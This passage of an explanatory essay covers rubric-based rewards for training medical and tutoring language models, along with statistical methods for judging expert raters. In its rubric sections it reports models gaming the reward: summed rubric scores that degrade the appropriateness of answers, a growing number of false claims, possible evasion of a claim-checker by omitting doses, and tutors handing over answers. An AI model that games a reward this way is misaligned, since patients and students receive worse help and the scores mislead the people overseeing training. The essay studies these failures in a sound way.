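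Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, one group might contain the urgent examination, the reason for it and the warning about medicine, with a combined weight of 2.6. The other would contain the ambulance signs and the feeding advice, with a weight of 1.0. Answer A still scores 0.72, but answer C falls to 1.0/3.6, or 0.28. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which cancels the group's credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

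The researchers also tried other changes, always with the same model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, answers about 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Points added up, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
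| Groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Shortening the answers or changing the weights made almost no difference, but all four methods that avoided adding up scores for individual criteria helped. This is good evidence that adding up the scores causes part of the damage. Giving one overall mark worked as well as the more elaborate method, and was also the version Gunjal and colleagues found best.

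But even ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. The study attributes the rest mainly to adding scores across groups, which lets an answer make up for failing one group by passing another. Its own results cast doubt on this explanation, because appropriateness was no higher when all the criteria were in a single group and there was nothing to add up. Judge error probably accounts for some of the remaining loss. A judge from the same family as the training judge passed some answers that a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, failed. This happened on about a quarter of the physicians' shared criteria before training and nearly half after.

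The researchers also trained a model only to imitate sample answers released with the rubrics. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and it beat ordinary rubric training on HealthBench as well, although its score on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points. Imitation therefore did better on what the flawed reward was meant to improve, whereas in Go, learning from wins easily beat imitation.

### Verdicts from models

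Physicians wrote the criteria behind some of these figures, but language models graded the answers against them, and language models alone judged overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human experts on single criteria, and the agreement (a macro-F1 of about 0.8) was within the range found between human graders. This supports the finding about judge error, but it is weaker evidence that the original model's answers were better overall, because a judge model biased against long answers could produce the same result.

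In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared answers from trained and untrained models without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science they disagreed, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferring the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. At least one of them must be a very poor judge of scientific answers, but the comparison doesn't show which. To settle which model gives better medical answers, a few hundred blind comparisons by clinicians would help more than adding judge models.

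### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid having to judge which of two answers is better by deliberately making one worse. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study, did this with 500 HealthBench questions and two other medical benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 answered each question, then another model inserted a single error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. Automatic checks rejected edits that changed too much or had no plausible effect on the patient's care. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions, invented studies and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care.

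Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. They judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment in 80.3% of the reviews. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most disagreements were about errors such as overconfidence, which can mislead a patient without changing the treatment.

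The researchers then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. A pair counts 1 if the original scores higher, 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0 if the version with the error scores higher. The average would be 1 if the error always lowered the score and 0.5 if it never changed the score. HealthBench averaged 0.599, which is weak. For example, if 60% of pairs tied, the original won 30% and the version with the error won 10%, the average would be 0.6. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. HealthBench Professional, a newer test with about two criteria per question instead of eleven, did little better than chance.

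Rubrics were better at detecting errors that their writers could anticipate, such as the wrong treatment or advice to wait in an emergency. They mostly missed wrong doses, wrong thresholds (for example, a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80) and unsupported extra diagnoses. In one case, a dose a hundred times too high barely changed the score. A physician can write a criterion that checks for the right drug, but can't write one for every number that a model might get wrong. The reviewers strongly agreed that dose and threshold errors could change a patient's treatment, so medical ambiguity doesn't explain these misses.

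Planted errors may differ from the ones models make by themselves, and nobody had confirmed that the original answers were free of mistakes. The study also didn't train a model. But if a hundredfold overdose doesn't lower the reward, training on that reward won't discourage it. Such errors may even become more common, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers contained more claims as training went on, including more false ones.

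### Attempts at repair

One fix is to penalize false statements. Under ordinary scoring, wrong and missing facts both score zero, so guessing can't lower the score. Zhu and colleagues had their judge give +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. With three criteria, an answer that gets two right and one wrong scores (1 + 1 − 1)/3, the same as an answer that gets one right and omits the others.

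Negative credit seems to have helped. Training on the agreed criteria with ordinary scoring lowered the PubMedQA score from 76.4 to 64.8, and negative credit brought it back to 71.6. It also raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4. However, the rewards are still added up, so an answer with nine correct points and one dangerous falsehood still scores 0.8.

Small differences between these versions are also hard to trust, because the researchers trained each version only once and a second run might have given quite different results. For example, the IFEval score went from 44.4 to 74.7 after they added the method's last step, which breaks ties between equally scored answers. That step affected only 90 of about 15,500 groups of answers, so it is unlikely to have directly caused such a large change.

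Another repair checks the claims in an answer against outside sources. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 380 pairs where the rubric had given both versions the same score. A program broke each answer into claims, searched for evidence and flagged the claims it could not support. It found about 78% of the planted errors, including many of the wrong doses that rubrics miss. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes, but nobody checked. The program could already be useful for warning human readers, but using it as a reward would be risky because a model could avoid the penalty by making fewer checkable claims, for example by leaving out doses.

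The researchers also tried adding a criterion for each type of error. With these criteria, the judge caught 90.6% of invented evidence but only 61.8% of treatment errors, even though the rubric described exactly what to look for. The judge also flagged real studies as invented, particularly those published after its training data ended.

A third approach is to change the rubric during training, as the model finds new ways to exploit it. After each stage, Fan and Yoon's system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model keeps failing and rewrites ambiguous ones. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a rewrite only if it keeps the criterion's meaning and brings the judge's judgements closer to those of a panel of stronger models. The judge must separately confirm that the required content is present and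 supported.

On PubMedQA, the three models trained this way scored 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with a fixed rubric. One criterion in those rubrics contained the known answer, so this was close to training with an answer key. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 10.6 with a fixed rubric and 13.0 with an adaptive one. But it scored 13.3 when trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that changes how the model learns from the rewards without changing the rubric. These results don't show that adaptive rubrics, though a sensible idea, are worth the extra work, particularly since each setting had only one training run.

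Of these measures, using a stronger judge has the best evidence, followed by grouping criteria or marking the answer as a whole. None has yet produced a trained model that keeps its gains in coverage without giving less appropriate answers than the model it started from.

### Tutors that give away the answer

In teaching, the same problem appears as a conflict between rewarding task success and rewarding teaching quality. A tutor should help the student solve an exercise, and the quickest way is to give them the solution. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) cites research in which tutors tuned to give direct answers did well on task success but badly on teaching quality.

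*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) puts both into the reward. A language model acts as the tutor and discusses a problem with another model that plays the student. Afterwards the simulated student attempts the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts is the first reward. The second comes from several LLM judges, who assess whether the tutor taught well. The researchers used more than one so that the tutor wouldn't learn to suit a single judge. A weight, λ, sets how much the judges' verdict counts. In simplified form, the reward is

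r = s + λp

where s is the student's success rate and p is 1 if the judges approve of the teaching and 0 if they don't.

Suppose one tutor gives away the answer and its student succeeds 95% of the time, while another asks guiding questions and its student succeeds 70% of the time. The first gets a reward of 0.95 and the second gets 0.70 + λ, where λ is the bonus for teaching that satisfies the judges, so training favours giving away the answer whenever λ is below 0.25. If λ is 1, a third tutor that asks questions the judges like, but whose student succeeds only 20% of the time, gets 1.20 and also beats the tutor that gives away the answer. No value of λ is simply correct, because it expresses how much success on today's problem someone is willing to give up for better teaching.

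The researchers also tried a stricter version, in which the tutor receives a fixed penalty for any conversation that fails the judges' test, however well the student does. This applies the idea behind ProRubric's groups to a whole conversation.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) takes this further with two pass-or-fail conditions. Everything the tutor says must be correct, and it must not hand over the solution, either directly or by leaving the student only a trivial step. An LLM judge checks both, using only the messages that the student sees. The reward itself is based on improvement, not success:

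gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A student who goes from 40% to 70% correct and one who goes from 80% to 90% have each made half of the possible progress, so both have a gain of 0.5. The tutor gets no reward for a student who could already do the problem.

Strict conditions also have drawbacks. A tutor that makes one slip in an otherwise excellent lesson gets the same failing score as one that teaches nonsense. If most conversations in a group fail, the model has little to learn from, as with any pass-or-fail reward. A beginner who is completely stuck may learn more from a worked solution than from another hint, but the second condition rules that out.

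Both rewards also depend on the simulated student. A language model playing a struggling 12-year-old may already be able to solve the problem, in which case even a bad tutor appears to succeed. *PEARL* (2026), which trains tutors to teach by asking questions, tries to prevent this with a simulator that first sets what the student knows and misunderstands, and only then writes the student's replies. Its reward also combines teaching quality with correctness, and balancing the two required a new training method.

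*StudentSim* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice of simulator matters. The researchers trained chess tutors, which avoids some of the difficulty because chess moves can be scored without asking anyone to judge the teaching. The tutor gives advice, the simulated student chooses a new move, and the reward is the quality of that move. One tutor trained with a simulator built to behave like real students, another trained with GPT-5.4 playing a student, and a third had no reinforcement learning. In a study with people, the tutor trained with the realistic simulator did best on all three measures. The researchers call this a proof of concept. A better move straight after advice is still a surrogate outcome, because the player may not find such a move alone in the next game.

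## Testing an expert against known answers and later outcomes

A hospital manager with no medical training may have to choose between two specialists who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to make such a choice sensibly. The manager can compare the specialists' arguments, count how many other experts agree with each, look at their credentials and standing, ask whether either has an interest in the answer, and check how often each has been right before.

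A layperson can rarely check a specialist's premises. They may notice that only one of two specialists answers every objection, but a practised speaker can do that without being right. Counting supporters is risky because some may have adopted the specialist's opinion without checking it. If a former student is 80% likely to agree with her professor whether he is right or wrong, her agreement adds no support for his opinion. It would count as evidence only if she were more likely to agree when he was right. Credentials have the same weakness, because they mostly show that earlier experts approved of someone's methods and beliefs. A layperson can more easily find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites research on published reports about new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded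 by drug companies. An interest is a reason to trust an expert less, but it doesn't show what the right answer is.

Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence that someone is an expert. He argues that laypeople can often check answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because many questions become easy later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't, especially when there were so many possible answers that guessing would rarely have worked.

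Goldman extends this to treatments, since a layperson can see whether a patient gets better. He adds that the patient should recover faster than untreated patients do. This is much harder to check than whether an eclipse happened, as the trial of compression stockings showed.

He also concedes that a juror can't look up the past results of two expert witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, is more pessimistic about laypeople's chances. But a developer who pays experts for labels is better placed than a juror, because the developer can test them.

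### Scoring probabilities

Experts are often unsure, and a test that only counts right and wrong answers ignores how sure they were. The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes this into account. For each case, the expert gives a probability p that something is true, and the outcome o is later recorded as 1 if it was true and 0 if not. The score is the average of the squared differences:

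Brier score = Σ (p − o)² / N

where N is the number of cases. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 0.

Suppose a doctor estimates the chance of infection for each of ten patients, seven of whom turn out to have one. A doctor who says 90% every time scores (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.25. One who says 70% every time scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21, which is better because lower scores are better. The first doctor is so overconfident that they do no better than someone who knows nothing and always says 50%, who would also score 0.25.

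The score also rewards honesty. If a doctor believes the probability is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. A doctor paid according to this score would therefore gain nothing by sounding more certain or more cautious than they are.

The doctor who always says 70% is well *calibrated*, which means that things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. But this doctor can't tell an infected patient from a healthy one. That ability is called *discrimination*, and the Brier score can be split to show both:

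Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

Here b is the share of all cases that prove true. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the cases given that probability prove true. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and b. If seven of ten patients have an infection, b is 0.7 and b(1 − b) is 0.21.

| What the doctor says | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
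|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for everyone | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% for five infected patients, 40% for the other five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 60% for all seven infected patients, 50% for the other three | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The last doctor separates the patients perfectly but scores worse than the one above, because the stated probabilities are much too far from 0% and 100%. A developer would still want this doctor's labels, because once the pattern is clear, a program can turn every 60% into a yes and every 50% into a no. No such correction would help the doctor who says 70% for everyone, since those answers don't distinguish one patient from another.

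The Brier score penalizes errors in both directions equally, so giving a patient with cancer a 10% chance of having it gets the same penalty as giving a healthy patient a 90% chance. Where missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm, the developer should also count the two kinds of error separately.

### Cooke's classical model

Sometimes a decision depends on a number that nobody has measured, such as how many patients will need intensive care in an epidemic that has just begun. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the *classical model* for combining experts' estimates of such numbers. Colson and Cooke explain in *Expert Elicitation* that experts answer the real questions along with *calibration questions*, which come from the same field and have known answers. How well they do on the calibration questions determines how much their other answers count.

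For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* uses the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The expert therefore gives a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, 45% that it is between low and middle, 45% that it is between middle and high, and 5% that it is above the high value. If a well-calibrated expert answers twenty questions, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers should fall in these four ranges, in that order.

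The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were accurate would do at least this badly by chance. For N questions it is approximately

C = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

where pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in range i, sᵢ is the share that did, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 times scores 0.62, since chance easily explains a difference that small. One whose answers fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 times scores 0.006. That expert said the truth would lie outside the range from low to high one time in ten, and it did so eight times in twenty.

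Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so the method also scores *information*, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. Suppose the question is what percentage of patients will have a side effect. If every value from 0 to 100 counts as equally likely beforehand, the information in an answer is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the scale that range i covers. An expert who answers 10, 30 and 70 scores 0.29, while one who answers 28, 30 and 32 scores 2.59.

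Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes how the two scores combine into one, which determines each expert's weight. The usual rule multiplies them and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a threshold. If the cautious expert has a calibration score of 0.62 and the bold one 0.006, the products are 0.18 and 0.016. The cautious expert gets about 92% of the weight, despite giving much wider ranges. With a threshold of 0.01, the bold expert would get none.

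This method has been tested more than most ways of using experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 studies in which 516 experts gave 6,508 answers to calibration questions, or about 13 each. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally in 33 of these studies. Performance weighting did better in 32.

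That result makes the method look better than it is, because the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights on some of the questions and tested them on the rest. With ten questions, for example, they could set the weights on eight, score the combined answers on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the two. Performance weights still did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted answers were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones.

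Splitting the calibration questions shows that success on some carries over to others, but not that it carries over to the real questions, whose answers are usually unknown. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that a true test of this is rarely possible. A doctor who knows last year's infection figures may have no special insight into a new virus. This objection is weakest when the calibration questions closely resemble the real ones, for example when doctors predict results for patients they have never seen but whose records already exist. It is strong when the questions mainly test memory of published figures.

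### Hidden test items

A developer who buys yes-or-no labels can run a simpler test by hiding cases with known answers among the ordinary ones, as English exam boards do to check their markers. Hiding these cases matters because people work more carefully when they know someone is checking.

A small number of items is enough to catch someone who isn't reading the cases. If yes and no answers are equally common, someone who guesses will get at least 15 of 20 right only about 2% of the time. An expert who is right 80% of the time will reach 15 in about four tests out of five. A developer who dismissed everyone below 15 would therefore lose about one in five of these good experts, so it would be better to give people who score below 15 another twenty items before deciding.

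Telling a good expert from an adequate one takes far more. Suppose one doctor is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and they label different cases. The number of test items that each of them needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two equally good doctors, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The second bracket is the combined variance of their results. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, 0.1², detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many cases.

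At five minutes a case, 290 test items take a doctor about 24 hours and cost $3,625 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier. If one case in twenty is a test item, as is typical in exam marking, the doctor has to label 5,800 cases to complete the comparison, and the training run may be over by then.

Giving both doctors the same cases can reduce the number needed to tell which is better, because only cases that exactly one of them gets right distinguish them. If that happens on 20% of cases, about 155 shared cases are enough. The developer can more easily find out whether a group of thirty doctors is accurate on average, which takes only a few cases from each, but this doesn't show which doctors to keep.

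The test is only as reliable as its answers. A later biopsy may supply the answer for a scan, but the "known" answer for a piece of health advice is often a panel's verdict, so the test measures agreement with the panel. Developers also tend to choose clear cases because they can be sure of the answers, and someone who does well on those may struggle with difficult ones. Experts can recognise items that come up repeatedly. A contractor who secretly gives every case to a chatbot may also pass, particularly if the items come from published examinations.

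### Radiologists who see similar patients

Hospital records contain far more decisions than any developer could pay for, and they include some of the outcomes. But confounding usually makes it unfair to compare doctors by their outcomes, because the best specialists often get the hardest cases.

Doctors can be compared more fairly when chance decides which patients they see. In many hospitals, the next scan goes to whichever radiologist is free, so over thousands of scans each radiologist sees much the same mix of patients. Researchers call this *quasi-random* assignment because the result is similar to assigning patients by lottery. The mix can still differ, for instance if the night shift gets sicker patients, so researchers compare patients who arrived at the same hospital at similar times.

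Suppose two radiologists each read the chest scans of 1,000 patients, and 100 patients in each group have pneumonia.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with pneumonia | 80 | 120 |
| Diagnosed and had pneumonia | 70 | 60 |
| Diagnosed but did not have it | 10 | 60 |
| Had it but went undiagnosed | 30 | 40 |

B diagnoses pneumonia more often than A but also misses more cases, so B must be worse at distinguishing patients who have pneumonia from those who don't. If B differed from A only in being more worried about missing pneumonia, B would miss fewer cases than A.

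A hospital's records wouldn't contain the whole table. They show how many patients each radiologist diagnosed, and some missed cases are discovered when patients return sicker, but the records may never show which of the diagnosed patients were healthy. We can still calculate the difference in false alarms because the two radiologists saw similar groups of patients. A radiologist's false alarms equal the diagnoses plus the missed cases minus the patients who really had pneumonia. That last number is the same for both radiologists, so it cancels out. B made 40 more diagnoses and missed 10 more cases, so B raised 50 more false alarms, whatever the true number of pneumonia cases.

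Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used quasi-random assignment to separate radiologists' skill from their preferences, such as how much they fear missing a disease. They estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia. Radiologists who diagnosed it more often also tended to miss more cases, as B does. Researchers had usually assumed that doctors treat similar patients differently only because of their preferences.

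Someone trying to make the experts agree might tell B to diagnose as rarely as A. Their rates would then match, but B would miss even more cases, because B would be no better at judging which patients have the condition. B needs training or a second reader.

Chan and colleagues can only partly identify radiologists' skill and preferences. Some patients with missed pneumonia recover or go to another hospital, and if this happens more often for one radiologist's patients than another's, the comparison between the two radiologists will be wrong.

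### Testing for heart attacks

Outcomes can also reveal mistakes that a whole group of doctors shares. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a blocked artery in the heart. The definitive test is invasive and can cause kidney failure or a stroke, but an undetected blockage can kill. The researchers used the records of 246,265 visits to a leading American hospital from 2010 to 2015. They trained a model on two thirds of the data to predict test results from what was in the record when the doctor decided, then applied it to the remaining third.

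Mullainathan and Obermeyer didn't count every disagreement with the model as a doctor's error, because the doctors had seen the patients. Their data show that this caution was justified, since the doctors evidently had information that the model lacked. Most of the analysis left out electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, because they were available for only some patients. When the researchers added them for those patients, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, including every untested patient whom the model had put at highest risk.

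The researchers therefore used the model only to choose which cases to examine, and judged whether the model or the doctors were right from patients' outcomes. For tested patients, they had the test results. Testing looked worthwhile on average, at $89,714 per year of life saved, but the average combined some very useful tests with many that almost never found anything. The researchers estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

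Untested patients had no test results, so the researchers looked at what happened to them over the next thirty days. Those with a high predicted risk had serious heart problems at a rate above the threshold at which existing guidelines call for testing, and a third of these events ended in death. Doctors seem more likely to have overlooked the risk than to have recognised it and judged the patients too frail for invasive treatment, because many of these patients hadn't received even an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless.

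As a further check, the researchers compared patients who arrived at the same hour and on the same day of the week but by chance got different shifts of staff, some of which tested more than others. Across all patients, shifts that tested more had no clear effect on health. Among high-risk patients, however, the death rate over the following year was 2.5 percentage points (32%) lower on the shifts that tested most.

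The doctors were thus testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Patients with chest pain, the best-known symptom of a heart attack, were especially likely to be tested unnecessarily.

The study is stronger evidence about groups of patients than about any one decision. Its estimate of how many more patients should have had a test ranges widely, from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number who did. The results show that undertesting was a real problem at this hospital, but not how large it was.

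### Teachers' value-added scores

Schools can compare teachers by their pupils' test results, but head teachers don't usually assign pupils at random. Value-added scores try to correct for this by crediting teachers only with how far their pupils' results exceed a statistical prediction. If a class was predicted to average 60 marks and averages 63, the teacher's value added is 3 marks.

The correction works only if the model includes everything about the pupils that affects their results. A head teacher might give a patient teacher the pupils whose parents are divorcing, and the model would then attribute their poor results to the teacher. To test whether this is a serious problem, researchers can score teachers in one year and assign classes to them at random the next.

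In *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement* (2008), Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger tested teacher scores against later outcomes in 78 pairs of Los Angeles classes. Teachers were randomly assigned to the classes within each pair. Scores that took account of pupils' earlier results predicted the differences in achievement between the classes well, with no clear sign of bias.

The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, repeated the test on a larger scale in six American school districts. In *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) combined three measures from the 2009–10 school year: value added, scores for filmed lessons, and pupils' survey answers. They adjusted all three for the pupils' characteristics.

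The researchers also allowed for luck. A teacher whose pupils beat the prediction by 0.20 standard deviations probably had an unusually good year, so the best forecast for the next year is lower. If 40% of such an advantage usually lasts, the forecast is 0.08 standard deviations. They estimated this percentage from how much teachers' scores changed between years.

In 2010–11 researchers randomly assigned classes to teachers within the same school, grade and subject. They then divided the teachers into twenty groups of about forty, ordered by forecast, and compared the forecasts with the results. Groups with higher forecasts achieved higher scores, and the differences were about as large as predicted.

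Many pupils ended up with a different teacher from the one the lottery assigned, so only about 30% of the intended difference in teachers' effectiveness reached the pupils. If the lottery gave one class a teacher who was 0.10 standard deviations better, the teachers its pupils had were only about 0.03 better on average. The researchers adjusted their forecasts for this. The test is still fair, but small differences are harder to measure precisely.

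Kane and colleagues also checked whether the effective teachers were only preparing pupils well for the state test. Some pupils took a second test, which required them to explain mathematical ideas or write about what they had read. Scores on this test rose by about 0.7 standard deviations for each standard deviation by which a teacher was expected to raise state scores. The effective teachers' pupils were also more likely to say that they enjoyed the class. These results are reassuring, but they cover a single year and don't rule out the pattern that Carrell and West looked for at the Air Force Academy, in which teaching that raises marks in one course might lower them in later ones.

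Forecasts that are right on average can be badly wrong about individuals. Some teachers who scored in the lowest tenth had classes that gained more than those of teachers with much higher scores, so a school that dismissed everyone in that tenth would lose some good teachers. A developer choosing whose lessons a tutoring system should imitate can tolerate such errors more easily, because the system learns from many teachers at once.

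### The dispute over bias

Not all researchers accepted that value-added scores are fair. Rothstein (2008), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, tested three common value-added models on data from North Carolina. A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what pupils learned in fourth grade, so a sound model should show no such effect, but all three showed large ones. Schools must have been assigning pupils to teachers in ways that the models failed to capture.

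This is good evidence of sorting, but sorting doesn't always distort the scores much. If schools assign pupils mainly by their earlier results, a model that includes those results can remove most of the distortion. Both experiments used random assignment to test for distortion directly, and they found little.

However, Kane and colleagues could assign pupils only within schools, so a teacher at a school with wealthy parents might still look better than an equally good one elsewhere. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) tested for this bias by examining how results changed when staff changed, using school and tax records for more than a million children. Suppose a grade has three teachers, and one is replaced by someone whose value added is 0.15 standard deviations higher. If the value-added scores are right, the grade's average test score should rise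 by about 0.05 standard deviations. It doesn't matter which pupils the new teacher gets, because the comparison uses the whole grade. Test results changed almost exactly as predicted, and Chetty and colleagues conclude that value-added models which include pupils' earlier test scores have little bias.

Rothstein later applied their method to North Carolina and found that when better-rated teachers arrived, the pupils' earlier scores were also better, which the new teachers shouldn't have been able to cause. Chetty and colleagues replied that some of these teachers had taught the same pupils in a lower grade and so could have caused part of the improvement. The two sides still disagree about how much bias remains. The case for the teachers' scores is strongest within a school, where lotteries support it. It is weaker between schools, because there it depends on assuming that nothing else about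 the pupils changed when the teachers did.

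## Assessing experts when no answer is known

A developer who asks three physicians whether a piece of health advice is safe often has no known answer to compare their judgements with. No later test, such as a biopsy, will settle the question, and the person who asked for the advice may never report what happened. The developer has only a record of how each physician judged each piece of advice. The developer can still use this record to estimate who is likely to be reliable, but only under certain assumptions about how people make mistakes.

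### Estimating error rates from disagreements

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate when the patient's true condition is unknown. Their data were five anaesthetists' ratings of how fit 45 patients were for an operation, on a four-point scale. The method begins with a guess at each patient's true class, which can simply be the most common rating. It then alternates between two steps:

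1. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each rater gives each wrong rating.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each class for each patient, so that raters who make fewer errors count for more.

The estimates change less each time, and the calculation stops when they settle. Statisticians call this a *latent-class model*, because the true class is latent, or hidden.

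The second step takes the share of cases in a class and multiplies it by the probability that each rater would give a case in that class the rating they gave. Suppose 20% of a system's answers are unsafe. A rater who is right 90% of the time calls one answer unsafe, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time call it safe.

| | If the answer is unsafe | If the answer is safe |
|---|---|---|
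| Share of all answers | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Better rater says "unsafe" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| One weaker rater says "safe" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Other weaker rater says "safe" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.0288 | 0.0288 |

The products are equal, so the answer has a 50% chance of being unsafe, although the majority called it safe. If the three raters make independent errors, their majority is right only 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the better rater alone. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* cites research that found that, in practice too, groups whose members differed widely in skill did worse than their best member.

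It may seem odd that disagreements alone could reveal the 90% and the 60%. Write a = 2p − 1 for a rater who is right with probability p, so that a is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. If two raters err independently, and equally often on safe and unsafe answers, they agree with probability

(1 + a₁a₂)/2

The better rater (a = 0.8) therefore agrees with each of the two weaker raters (a = 0.2) 58% of the time, and the weaker raters agree with each other 52% of the time. A developer who knows only these agreement rates can calculate the better rater's accuracy. The 58% rate means that the better rater's a multiplied by either weaker rater's a is 0.16, and the 52% rate means that the two weaker raters' a values multiply to 0.04. The square of the better rater's a is then 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, so a is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%.

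Estimating raters' accuracy from how often they agree requires at least three raters, because two raters provide only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies. The three don't all need to rate every case, as long as each pair has some cases in common. The estimates also require many cases. Even with 1,000 shared cases, a true agreement rate of 52% could easily come out as 50% or 54%, which would greatly change the estimates for all three raters.

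Medical researchers often have the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an old one that also makes mistakes. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed how to estimate both tests' error rates by using the two tests on two populations, with the disease more common in one than in the other. Each population gives three independent figures (the shares who test positive on both tests, on only the first and on only the second). The six figures are enough to solve for the six unknowns: each test's rate of missed cases, each test's rate of false alarms, and how common the disease is in each population. The method assumes that the tests err independently of each other and work equally well in both populations.

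### Mistakes that raters share

The agreement rates of 58% and 52% have a second explanation. Raters who were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time would produce the same rates, because reversing everyone's answers doesn't change how often they agree. To choose between the two explanations, the developer has to assume that raters are mostly right.

Weighting experts by their agreement with the majority is usually reasonable across a whole set of cases, but it can fail for one kind of case. Suppose five physicians grade answers that recommend compression stockings after a stroke. Four learned that the stockings prevent clots and pass every such answer. The fifth has read the trial that found they don't and fails them all. The method starts from the majority verdict, so it counts the fifth physician as wrong and gives her votes less weight, which makes the majority look more certain in the next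 round. It ends up rating four physicians as excellent and the only correct one as poor, and more answers about stockings would strengthen that result.

Even a few raters whose errors are correlated can distort the estimates. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time, but two of them always give the same answer because they trained together. Each of those two agrees with the third 68% of the time. The calculation above then gives the two an accuracy of 100% and the third an accuracy of 68%. Whenever the two call an answer safe, the model treats it as certainly safe, although they are wrong one time in five.

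*Clearing noisy annotations for computed tomography imaging* (2018) applies a similar idea to doctors who outline areas on scans. Each doctor's score is the average overlap between their outline and those of two colleagues who marked the same image. Repeated rounds reduce the influence of doctors with low scores. If most doctors draw the area too large, the one who draws it correctly loses influence.

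Outside information helps with this problem. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes software for the method, explains that researchers can include what they already know about the raters' quality or about especially common mistakes. A developer could also mix in some cases with known answers. If the fifth physician gets those right and the other four don't, the model can use the results as evidence that she is more reliable.

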